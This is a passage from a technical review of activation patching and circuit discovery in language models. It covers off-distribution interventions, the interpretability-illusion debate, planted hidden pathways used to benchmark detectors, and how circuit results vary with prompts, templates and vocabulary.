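Some pairs produce a state inside the region. For example, combining (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5) in the same way gives (0.5, 0.5). But Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex regions that are safe for every pair are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. If patches never leave the region, replacing one coordinate at a time can reach any combination of allowed values, so the region must contain all of those combinations, which means the coordinates must vary independently. Rotating the axes, as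 distributed alignment search (DAS) does, helps only if the region is a box along the new axes, and a disc is not a box along any axes.

The argument doesn't establish how far outside the region the patched point lands. If the two activations differ by only 0.05 in the patched coordinate, the patched activation is within 0.05 of the base activation, whatever the shape of the region. Close prompts therefore limit this problem, as they limit the interaction effect.

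### How far real interventions move activations

Grant and colleagues measured the shift for three interventions. The first adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions, and the second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. They ran both on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The third, Boundless DAS, learns which directions to swap and how many, and they ran it on a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama. For each intervention, they used the earth mover's distance to compare the altered activations with the natural ones it was meant to imitate. This is roughly the least average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set.

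In all three cases, the distance was larger than the distance between natural samples. But none of these interventions copies a whole activation from a second prompt, so the measurements are better evidence about constructed or partial edits than about ordinary patching. Grant and colleagues also stress that a shift alone doesn't make a method's conclusions wrong.

Some researchers check whether their patches produce unnatural activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that patched activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. The high similarity is weak evidence that the patched activations were natural, because most pairs of natural activations at the same positions had a similarity of at least 0.997. When all activations point in nearly the same direction, cosine similarity is hardly sensitive to the small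 differences that carry information. The paper also gives a better argument, which is that the shift was similar at several token positions but the patch had its effect at only one of them. General disruption would probably have affected the other positions too.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

A patch can move an activation outside its natural distribution without affecting later computation. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. If later layers use only the sign of a number, a patch can give that number an unusual size without changing the result.

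Grant and colleagues call the harmful cases pernicious. These cases involve hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output after an intervention. In their example, a network with three hidden units answers "A" if the units sum to more than zero and "B" otherwise. Adding the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B activation should change the answer to A.

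| Input | Activation | Hidden units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| A, second example | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| B, first example | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| B, second example | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| B, first example, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| B, second example, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

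Both patches succeed. The first works through the third hidden unit, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. The second produces exactly the hidden activations of an ordinary class A input, so the rest of the network runs as it would on that input. Both patched activations are 0.87 from the nearest natural one, so we can't use distance from natural activations to distinguish the two patches.

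A hidden pathway may also change the answer only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a context signal and a third answer, C, to the network. After the first patch, the network answers A when the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. On natural inputs, the network answers C only if the signal exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested the patch only with signals below 0.75 would get the expected answer every time.

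A patch that works through a hidden pathway still supports the claim that patching can control the output, but it doesn't support the claim that the model normally computes its answer this way.

### Training patches to resemble natural activations

Grant and colleagues propose adding a second term to the training of DAS, called the counterfactual latent loss:

loss = ½ ‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

Here ĥ is the patched activation and h* is an average of natural activations from inputs where the variables already have the values that the patch should produce. In the 7-billion-parameter model, giving this term a small weight reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a synthetic task, training only on a version of this loss reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting alignments also transferred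 better to classes that weren't used in the search.

The loss penalises harmless shifts as well as harmful ones. Grant and colleagues say it reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out. The loss's target can also be unnatural. For example, in the network with three hidden units, the average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network classifies as B.

For some hypotheses, no suitable natural input exists. Setting the carry to 0 in 17 + 25 combines the ones digits 7 and 5 with no carry, but adding 7 and 5 always produces one. If the model still holds those digits at the time of the patch, even a perfect intervention on the carry puts it in a state that ordinary text can't produce.

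### A learned direction that uses a dormant pathway

A patch along a single direction, like any patch, works only if the two prompts differ along that direction and later layers respond to the difference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. The first is a disconnected direction, along which the prompts differ with no effect on the output. The second is a dormant direction, which could affect the output but stays constant on natural inputs.

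Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The first number is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two:

1. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5).
2. Along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the two differ by 4/√2, and all of this difference comes from h₁.
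3. The patch adds (4/√2) · (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the patch had replaced h₃.

The variation in h₁ has made h₂ nonzero, although h₂ is zero on every real input. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch creates a pathway instead of revealing the one the network uses.

They then looked for it in GPT-2 small on IOI, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream just after it. In the table, a drop of 100% means the model on average favors neither name.

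| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

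Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the original answer. Removing the disconnected part of that direction also eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues tested all directions on new names and sentence templates, so memorised training examples don't explain the difference.

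In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer's output weights compress 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues expect such illusions in any MLP layer between two communicating components. The neurons take the residual stream as input, so their activations vary with the variable that the components share, and the output weights can write in nearly any direction. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is strong evidence that the patch doesn't depend on anything the layer has learned.

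They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. This may explain why Meng and colleagues' method for editing facts in MLP weights also works in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as a real part of how networks represent information. Natural activations vary along many directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part too.

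To show this, they apply the test to h₃, the direction everyone agrees is correct in the copying network. Without its disconnected part, h₃ becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the correct direction.

However, this calculation uses a remaining vector shorter than 1, while Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires a length of exactly 1. After rescaling, the patch gives 5 and h₃ passes. But the illusory direction then passes too, because only one direction affects the output of a network with a single output. The copying network is too small to show whether the test works, and the comparison with the whole MLP in GPT-2 is better evidence.

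Wu and colleagues' objection to the IOI experiment is stronger. The MLP patch changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of these prompts right. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component rarely changes an answer alone, and that three components with this effect would do so together. Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiment on facts, which trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and didn't test it on other pairs, so each direction may just mean "return the source's answer".

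The two groups disagree more about the word "illusion" than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, they got 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Neither group concludes that this MLP normally carries the position of the name. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream and checking the result by other means, such as finding which heads write to the direction.

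Most researchers would avoid the MLP direction anyway if they saw a low accuracy. The problem is harder to spot when a patch works nearly every time through a pathway the model doesn't use.

### Planting hidden pathways to test detectors

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, and the Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

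Each added unit computes max(0, u · x − b), where x is the input to a later MLP layer and u is a fixed direction. The threshold b is slightly above the maximum of u · x on the benchmark prompts, so the unit outputs zero on all of them but becomes active if an intervention raises u · x above b. After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and reran the intervention. If the answer changed back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They did this for 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

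In three of the four designs, the pathway makes individual neurons behave abnormally. In the fourth, it spreads over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unusual.

The most obvious detector is the distance between the patched activation and the nearest natural one. Liu and Chen's own test looks at later layers instead:

1. Record the range of each later MLP neuron at the final token, on natural prompts that give the same answer as the patched run.
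2. Repeat the patched run with every such neuron held within its range.
3. Measure how much of the logit difference disappears, relative to a typical natural logit difference.

Suppose a typical difference is 3, and the patched run's difference is 4 before this clamping and 0.5 after. The clamping removes 3.5, so the score is 3.5/3, or about 1.2. A shift that has no effect on later layers is harmless and scores zero.

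The table shows how well each detector separates wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. A value of 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation. The ranges cover all models and both tasks.

| Detector | Pathway visible in single neurons | Pathway within natural ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
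| Moving later activations towards natural ones, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance was below chance on the pronoun task in every model, so patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations can alter the answer through the planted pathways, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. This may partly reflect how strong they made the pathways. Still, a small distance doesn't guarantee the right mechanism. Nadaf's software for reward models uses a related measure to flag patches, the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations naturally vary in each direction. That measure was also unreliable in the benchmark, scoring 0.82 in one case and 0.28 in another.

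Clamping works well on pathways where single neurons leave their natural range, but that is close to what the test is designed to measure. Liu and Chen treat these pathways as a sanity check. Pathways that stay within natural ranges are more informative, and no detector was reliable on the pronoun task in Qwen.

DAS often found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it with a visible pathway present, at least 81% of its successes on the pronoun task in every model got most of their effect from the pathway. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, but 46 to 76% in the two largest models. They also ran a restricted version of DAS that couldn't use the direction it had found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions along which activations vary most. On the pronoun task, this version still succeeded in 8 to 26% of cases with visible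 pathways, mostly through those pathways.

In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activations in later layers reduced the pathway's share of ordinary DAS successes from nearly 100% to under 5%. Even with the penalty, restricted DAS's remaining successes on the pronoun task with visible pathways came almost entirely from those pathways.

### How common this is in unmodified models

The benchmark shows what happens when a convenient hidden pathway exists. To estimate how often real models have one, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the same models without planted pathways, adding IOI as a third task for all but Pythia-1.4B. They counted successes in which clamping removed more than a typical logit difference.

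| Intervention | GPT-2 and Pythia | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation patch | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adding a difference of averages | at most 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DAS | at most 0.8% | 0.0% |

Full activation patches, which most circuit studies use, produced no such successes in any model. This is consistent with the geometry, because a full patch never combines parts of two activations into one vector. Ordinary DAS also did well, although it tended to select the planted pathways when they were available. The unmodified models may lack shortcuts as easy to use as the planted ones.

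Restricted DAS was the exception, and only in Qwen. When Liu and Chen excluded the direction of greatest variation, 49 of its 154 successes on the agreement task (32%) depended on abnormal later activity. When they excluded the top four directions, 47 of 155 did (30%). On the pronoun task, the shares were 14% and 12%. None of Qwen's IOI successes depended on such activity, nor did any of the 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B with one direction excluded.

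All the Qwen cases occurred at the final token and involved normally active neurons that had left their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because, without planted pathways, nobody can confirm which mechanism produced the answer. Clamping can also make later layers compensate, which distorts the score. Restricted DAS is also unusual because it deliberately excludes the best direction, though a researcher might run something similar to check whether a variable is also stored elsewhere.

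The test can also miss patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism, so a zero in the table doesn't rule them out. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons were abnormal, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token. In IOI, which depends mostly on attention heads, it could miss a patch that made the heads behave abnormally.

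## How far results change with prompts, templates and vocabulary

A patching score is usually an average over many pairs of prompts. If S(c, x, x′) is the effect of patching component c between the clean prompt x and the corrupted prompt x′, the reported score is

S(c) = (1/n) · Σ S(c, xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

This average describes the n pairs in the dataset and may not hold for other pairs. The effect can change with the template, which is the sentence with gaps for names, places and objects. It can also change with the vocabulary that fills the gaps, for instance when rare words replace common ones. Even prompts with the same template and similar vocabulary can show different effects.

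### Single prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much edge effects vary between prompts in GPT-2 small. They patched every edge separately for each prompt pair, on IOI and on a year-completion task. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

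The average is still useful despite a spread of this size. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, or about 5% of the mean for exact patching. But when researchers build a circuit by keeping the highest-scoring edges, even a small error can change which edges near the cut-off are kept. One team in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe found edges with positive scores on some samples of a task and negative scores on others. The team resampled the training prompts many times and discarded the edges whose sign kept changing.

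Part of the instability comes from the approximation, and a better approximation reduces it. EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching, moves the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in small steps, then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces a method that instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step and adds the results. For example, if an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and stays at 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0, EAP-IG gives 1 × 1 = 1. The new method gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, the true change in the score. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset, the circuits found by the new method overlapped at least as much as those found by EAP-IG, and often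 more.

The faithfulness of a finished circuit also varies between prompts. Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit separately on two name orders, labelled with A for the indirect object and B for the subject. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is BABA, and the same sentence beginning "When Mary and John" is ABBA. Faithfulness was consistently higher for BABA. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, stretched up to 50%, and some prompts lay far outside it. The circuit therefore matches the model on average partly because prompts where it overshoots offset prompts where it falls short. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

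Wu and colleagues consider this kind of variation largely harmless. Faithfulness is calculated by dividing by the full model's effect, and they found that the worst scores tend to occur on prompts where that effect is small. This explains the extreme outliers well, but it explains less of the interquartile range, which a few odd prompts can't widen.

### Templates

The two name orders differ in more than their scores. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that a model answered correctly. For each attention head, their method looks for the earlier components whose contributions make the head attend where it does, and the directions in the residual stream that carry those contributions. It doesn't use patching. The dataset had 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of two name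 orders and 15 wordings.

The researchers then grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into one group for each name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead. In Gemma 2 2B, neither name order nor wording separated the groups cleanly. A dataset that mixes name orders therefore averages over two groups of circuits in GPT-2 small, but this may not be the main problem in other models.

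In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 attends to the indirect object in both ABBA and BABA prompts, but markedly different signals direct it there. In a BABA prompt with Jack and Kelly, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and S-inhibition head 8.6 sends a matching signal to the last token. In an ABBA prompt the indirect object comes first, so this cue isn't available, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about sentence structure. These descriptions of the signals are only suggestive, because a language model wrote them from texts where each signal was strong. An earlier study based on sparse autoencoders, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), also found subtle differences between the circuits for the two orders.

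Small changes of wording can change what a head responds to. In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues compared a prompt about people "working at the store" with one about people "commuting to the station", which contains an extra "to". Head 4.5 helps to detect the repeated name in both prompts, but in the second it also responds to the repeated "to".

Other researchers compare circuits by the overlap of their edges, usually with the Jaccard index:

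J = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in either circuit)

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 have an index of 60/140, or 0.43. Wu and colleagues extracted one circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with large overlap between circuits within each group and almost none across groups. The researchers conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because nobody can list all the templates that express the task.

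Milder rewording has much less effect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that rate texts. For Qwen2.5-7B on one task, the circuits found before and after rewording the instruction had an edge overlap of 75%. Circuits from two halves of the same data, with the instruction unchanged, overlapped by only 65 to 70%, so the 25% difference after rewording need not be due to the new wording.

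Méloux and colleagues found that rewording prompts changed circuits less than resampling did. They generated 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. Across all models and tasks, the average overlap was 0.56 for the resampled datasets, 0.79 for newly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. But the circuits also differed in quality. In Llama 3.2 1B on IOI, circuits from resampled data disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 16% for circuits from paraphrases. In the instruction-tuned version of that model, some of the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, so replacing a single edge lowers the overlap a lot. Overlap between such small and unfaithful circuits is weak evidence about how stable a good circuit would be.

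### Rare and common words in a copying task

Makou and colleagues changed only the vocabulary. Their 75 circuits come from a task in which meaning can't interfere. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to output the target. In the corrupted prompt, other random words replace the second copy of the five, so nothing repeats.

One study sorted words by how often they occur in the Pile, the Pythia models' training text, into four frequency bands. Each band had 703 lowercase words with the same mix of word lengths, and every sequence took all its words from one band. A fifth, control condition drew from all four bands in proportion to frequency. For each combination of five models and five conditions, the researchers generated three independent datasets and extracted a circuit from each with ACDC, which removes edges whose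 replacement barely changes the output. The four models with more than 70 million parameters got at least 92.9% of sequences right in every band. The smallest model got only 30% right on the rarest words and 67% on the most common, so its results are less reliable.

The circuits seemed to specialise when judged by their edges. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges than those for common words. In Pythia-1.4b, 15% of the edges found appeared in all five conditions, compared with 66% in the smallest model, which suggests larger models have more specialised circuitry.

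In tests of function, edges that seemed specific to rare words were nearly as useful for common ones. Makou and colleagues started from the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges that only one band's circuits had used. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81 to 97% as large as the gain on the band itself.

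Edge sets still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own bands. It vanished when the researchers replaced activations with zeros, and they suspect the original ablation method caused it. However, zero ablation reduced accuracy to near chance in the three largest models, which left little room for an advantage to appear, so a slight specialisation is still possible.

The edges common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in Pythia-1.4b. The edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Redundancy probably explains the difference. When either of two edges can do the same job, as in an OR structure, different extractions may keep different ones, so neither appears in every circuit.

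Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions on the residual stream at the last token. In the four larger models, when the activation came from a sequence in another frequency band, the model output that sequence's target at least 94% of the time, within 0.4 percentage points of the rate for two sequences in the same band. However, both the full models and the circuits reached the answer in later layers when the words were rare.

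These results depend on testing only the edges that ACDC selected. When the researchers kept every outgoing edge of the selected components, the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions rose by 22 points in the smallest model and from about 12% to about 97% in Pythia-1.4b. This looser test would give the same score to two circuits with the same heads but different edges, so it can't be used to tell whether the different edges matter.

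### A second task and a positive control

The researchers repeated the main comparisons on subject-verb agreement, with another 75 circuits. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. In the three bands with matched word lengths, band-specific edges again carried over, with 94 to 99% of their benefit reaching the other bands. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in all five models. Only Pythia-410m had a statistically significant advantage, of 1.9 points, on the band a circuit came from.

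Some results from the copying task didn't hold in the agreement task. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger in the agreement task. In the copying task, rare-word circuits had worked better on common words than common-word circuits did on rare words (92% against 72% in Pythia-1.4b), but in the agreement task the opposite was true in four of the five models. The difference in the copying task probably came from the size of the circuits, because a circuit with more edges is more likely to include those needed for words in another frequency band.

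A finding of no difference is informative only if the method can detect a difference that exists. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The models had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and use a memorised table after another. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the later attention heads damaged only the copying, and removing the later MLP layers damaged only the table lookup, so the two rules used different components. The same circuit search found the difference in all six. This control shows that the method can detect two entirely separate mechanisms, which is easier than detecting a difference in a model that uses mostly one mechanism and adjusts part of it for rare words.

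### Telling a new mechanism from a new circuit

Changing which words are swapped can change what an experiment measures. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names of an IOI sentence instead of the second subject, the prompts differed in other information, so finding other heads was the right result. Changing the vocabulary does not have this effect. In the copying task, the two prompts differ in whether the five words repeat, whichever band the words come from. If the search returns other edges for a new vocabulary, the model may process those words differently, or the search may have picked another of several routes that work equally well.

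A new template can change how a model must solve the task, or it can change only the wording. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) adds a sentence such as "Mary was happy" to the middle of an IOI prompt. Both names now repeat, so a rule that drops the repeated name no longer picks out Mary. The circuit for this prompt may differ from the original because the model needs another way to solve it. Replacing "store" with "restaurant" is less likely to change the circuit.

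Two checks help to separate these cases. The first repeats the extraction on fresh prompts of the same kind, which shows how much circuits differ when nothing of interest has changed. The second runs each circuit on every set of prompts. The table gives the results of both checks for the experiments by Makou and colleagues. Its last column is the share of the benefit from condition-specific edges that carries over to other conditions.

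| Comparison | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Benefit that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, frequency bands, Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Copying, frequency bands, Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |
| Agreement, frequency bands, Pythia-1.4b | 0.59 | 0.54 | 98% |
| Two rules, small transformers | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

An overlap of 0.37 between bands is weak evidence of different circuits, because repeated extraction gives 0.39. The evidence is stronger for the two rules, where the overlap is far below the level for repeated extraction and the edges specific to one rule don't help with the other. The two groups of templates that Wu and colleagues found are also a good candidate for a real difference, since the overlap within each group was high. Running each group's circuits on the other's prompts would be a stronger test.

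A circuit's edges can transfer between templates even when they carry different signals in each. Head 9.9, for example, receives different signals in ABBA and BABA prompts. Some of these could travel along the same edges, so a circuit found on one order might work on the other even though the computation differs. Patching activations from one template into another tests for such differences more directly. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used this test on a circuit that controls agreement. Activations from one template mostly worked about as well in another as in their own. The exception was the simplest template. Activations from the other templates worked in it, but its activations didn't work in them, which a test in only one direction could have missed.

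Reports should include the spread of the results as well as the average. Méloux and colleagues suggest resampling the data at least 100 times and calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative. Overlap alone is a strict test, since the copying circuits from Pythia-1.4b would fall far short of 0.8 across datasets from the same band, yet circuits from one dataset were about as accurate on another as on their own. A low overlap is a good reason not to interpret individual edges, but it doesn't show that the circuit fails on new prompts. Makou and colleagues suggest extracting a circuit several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about 5 points in their copying task.
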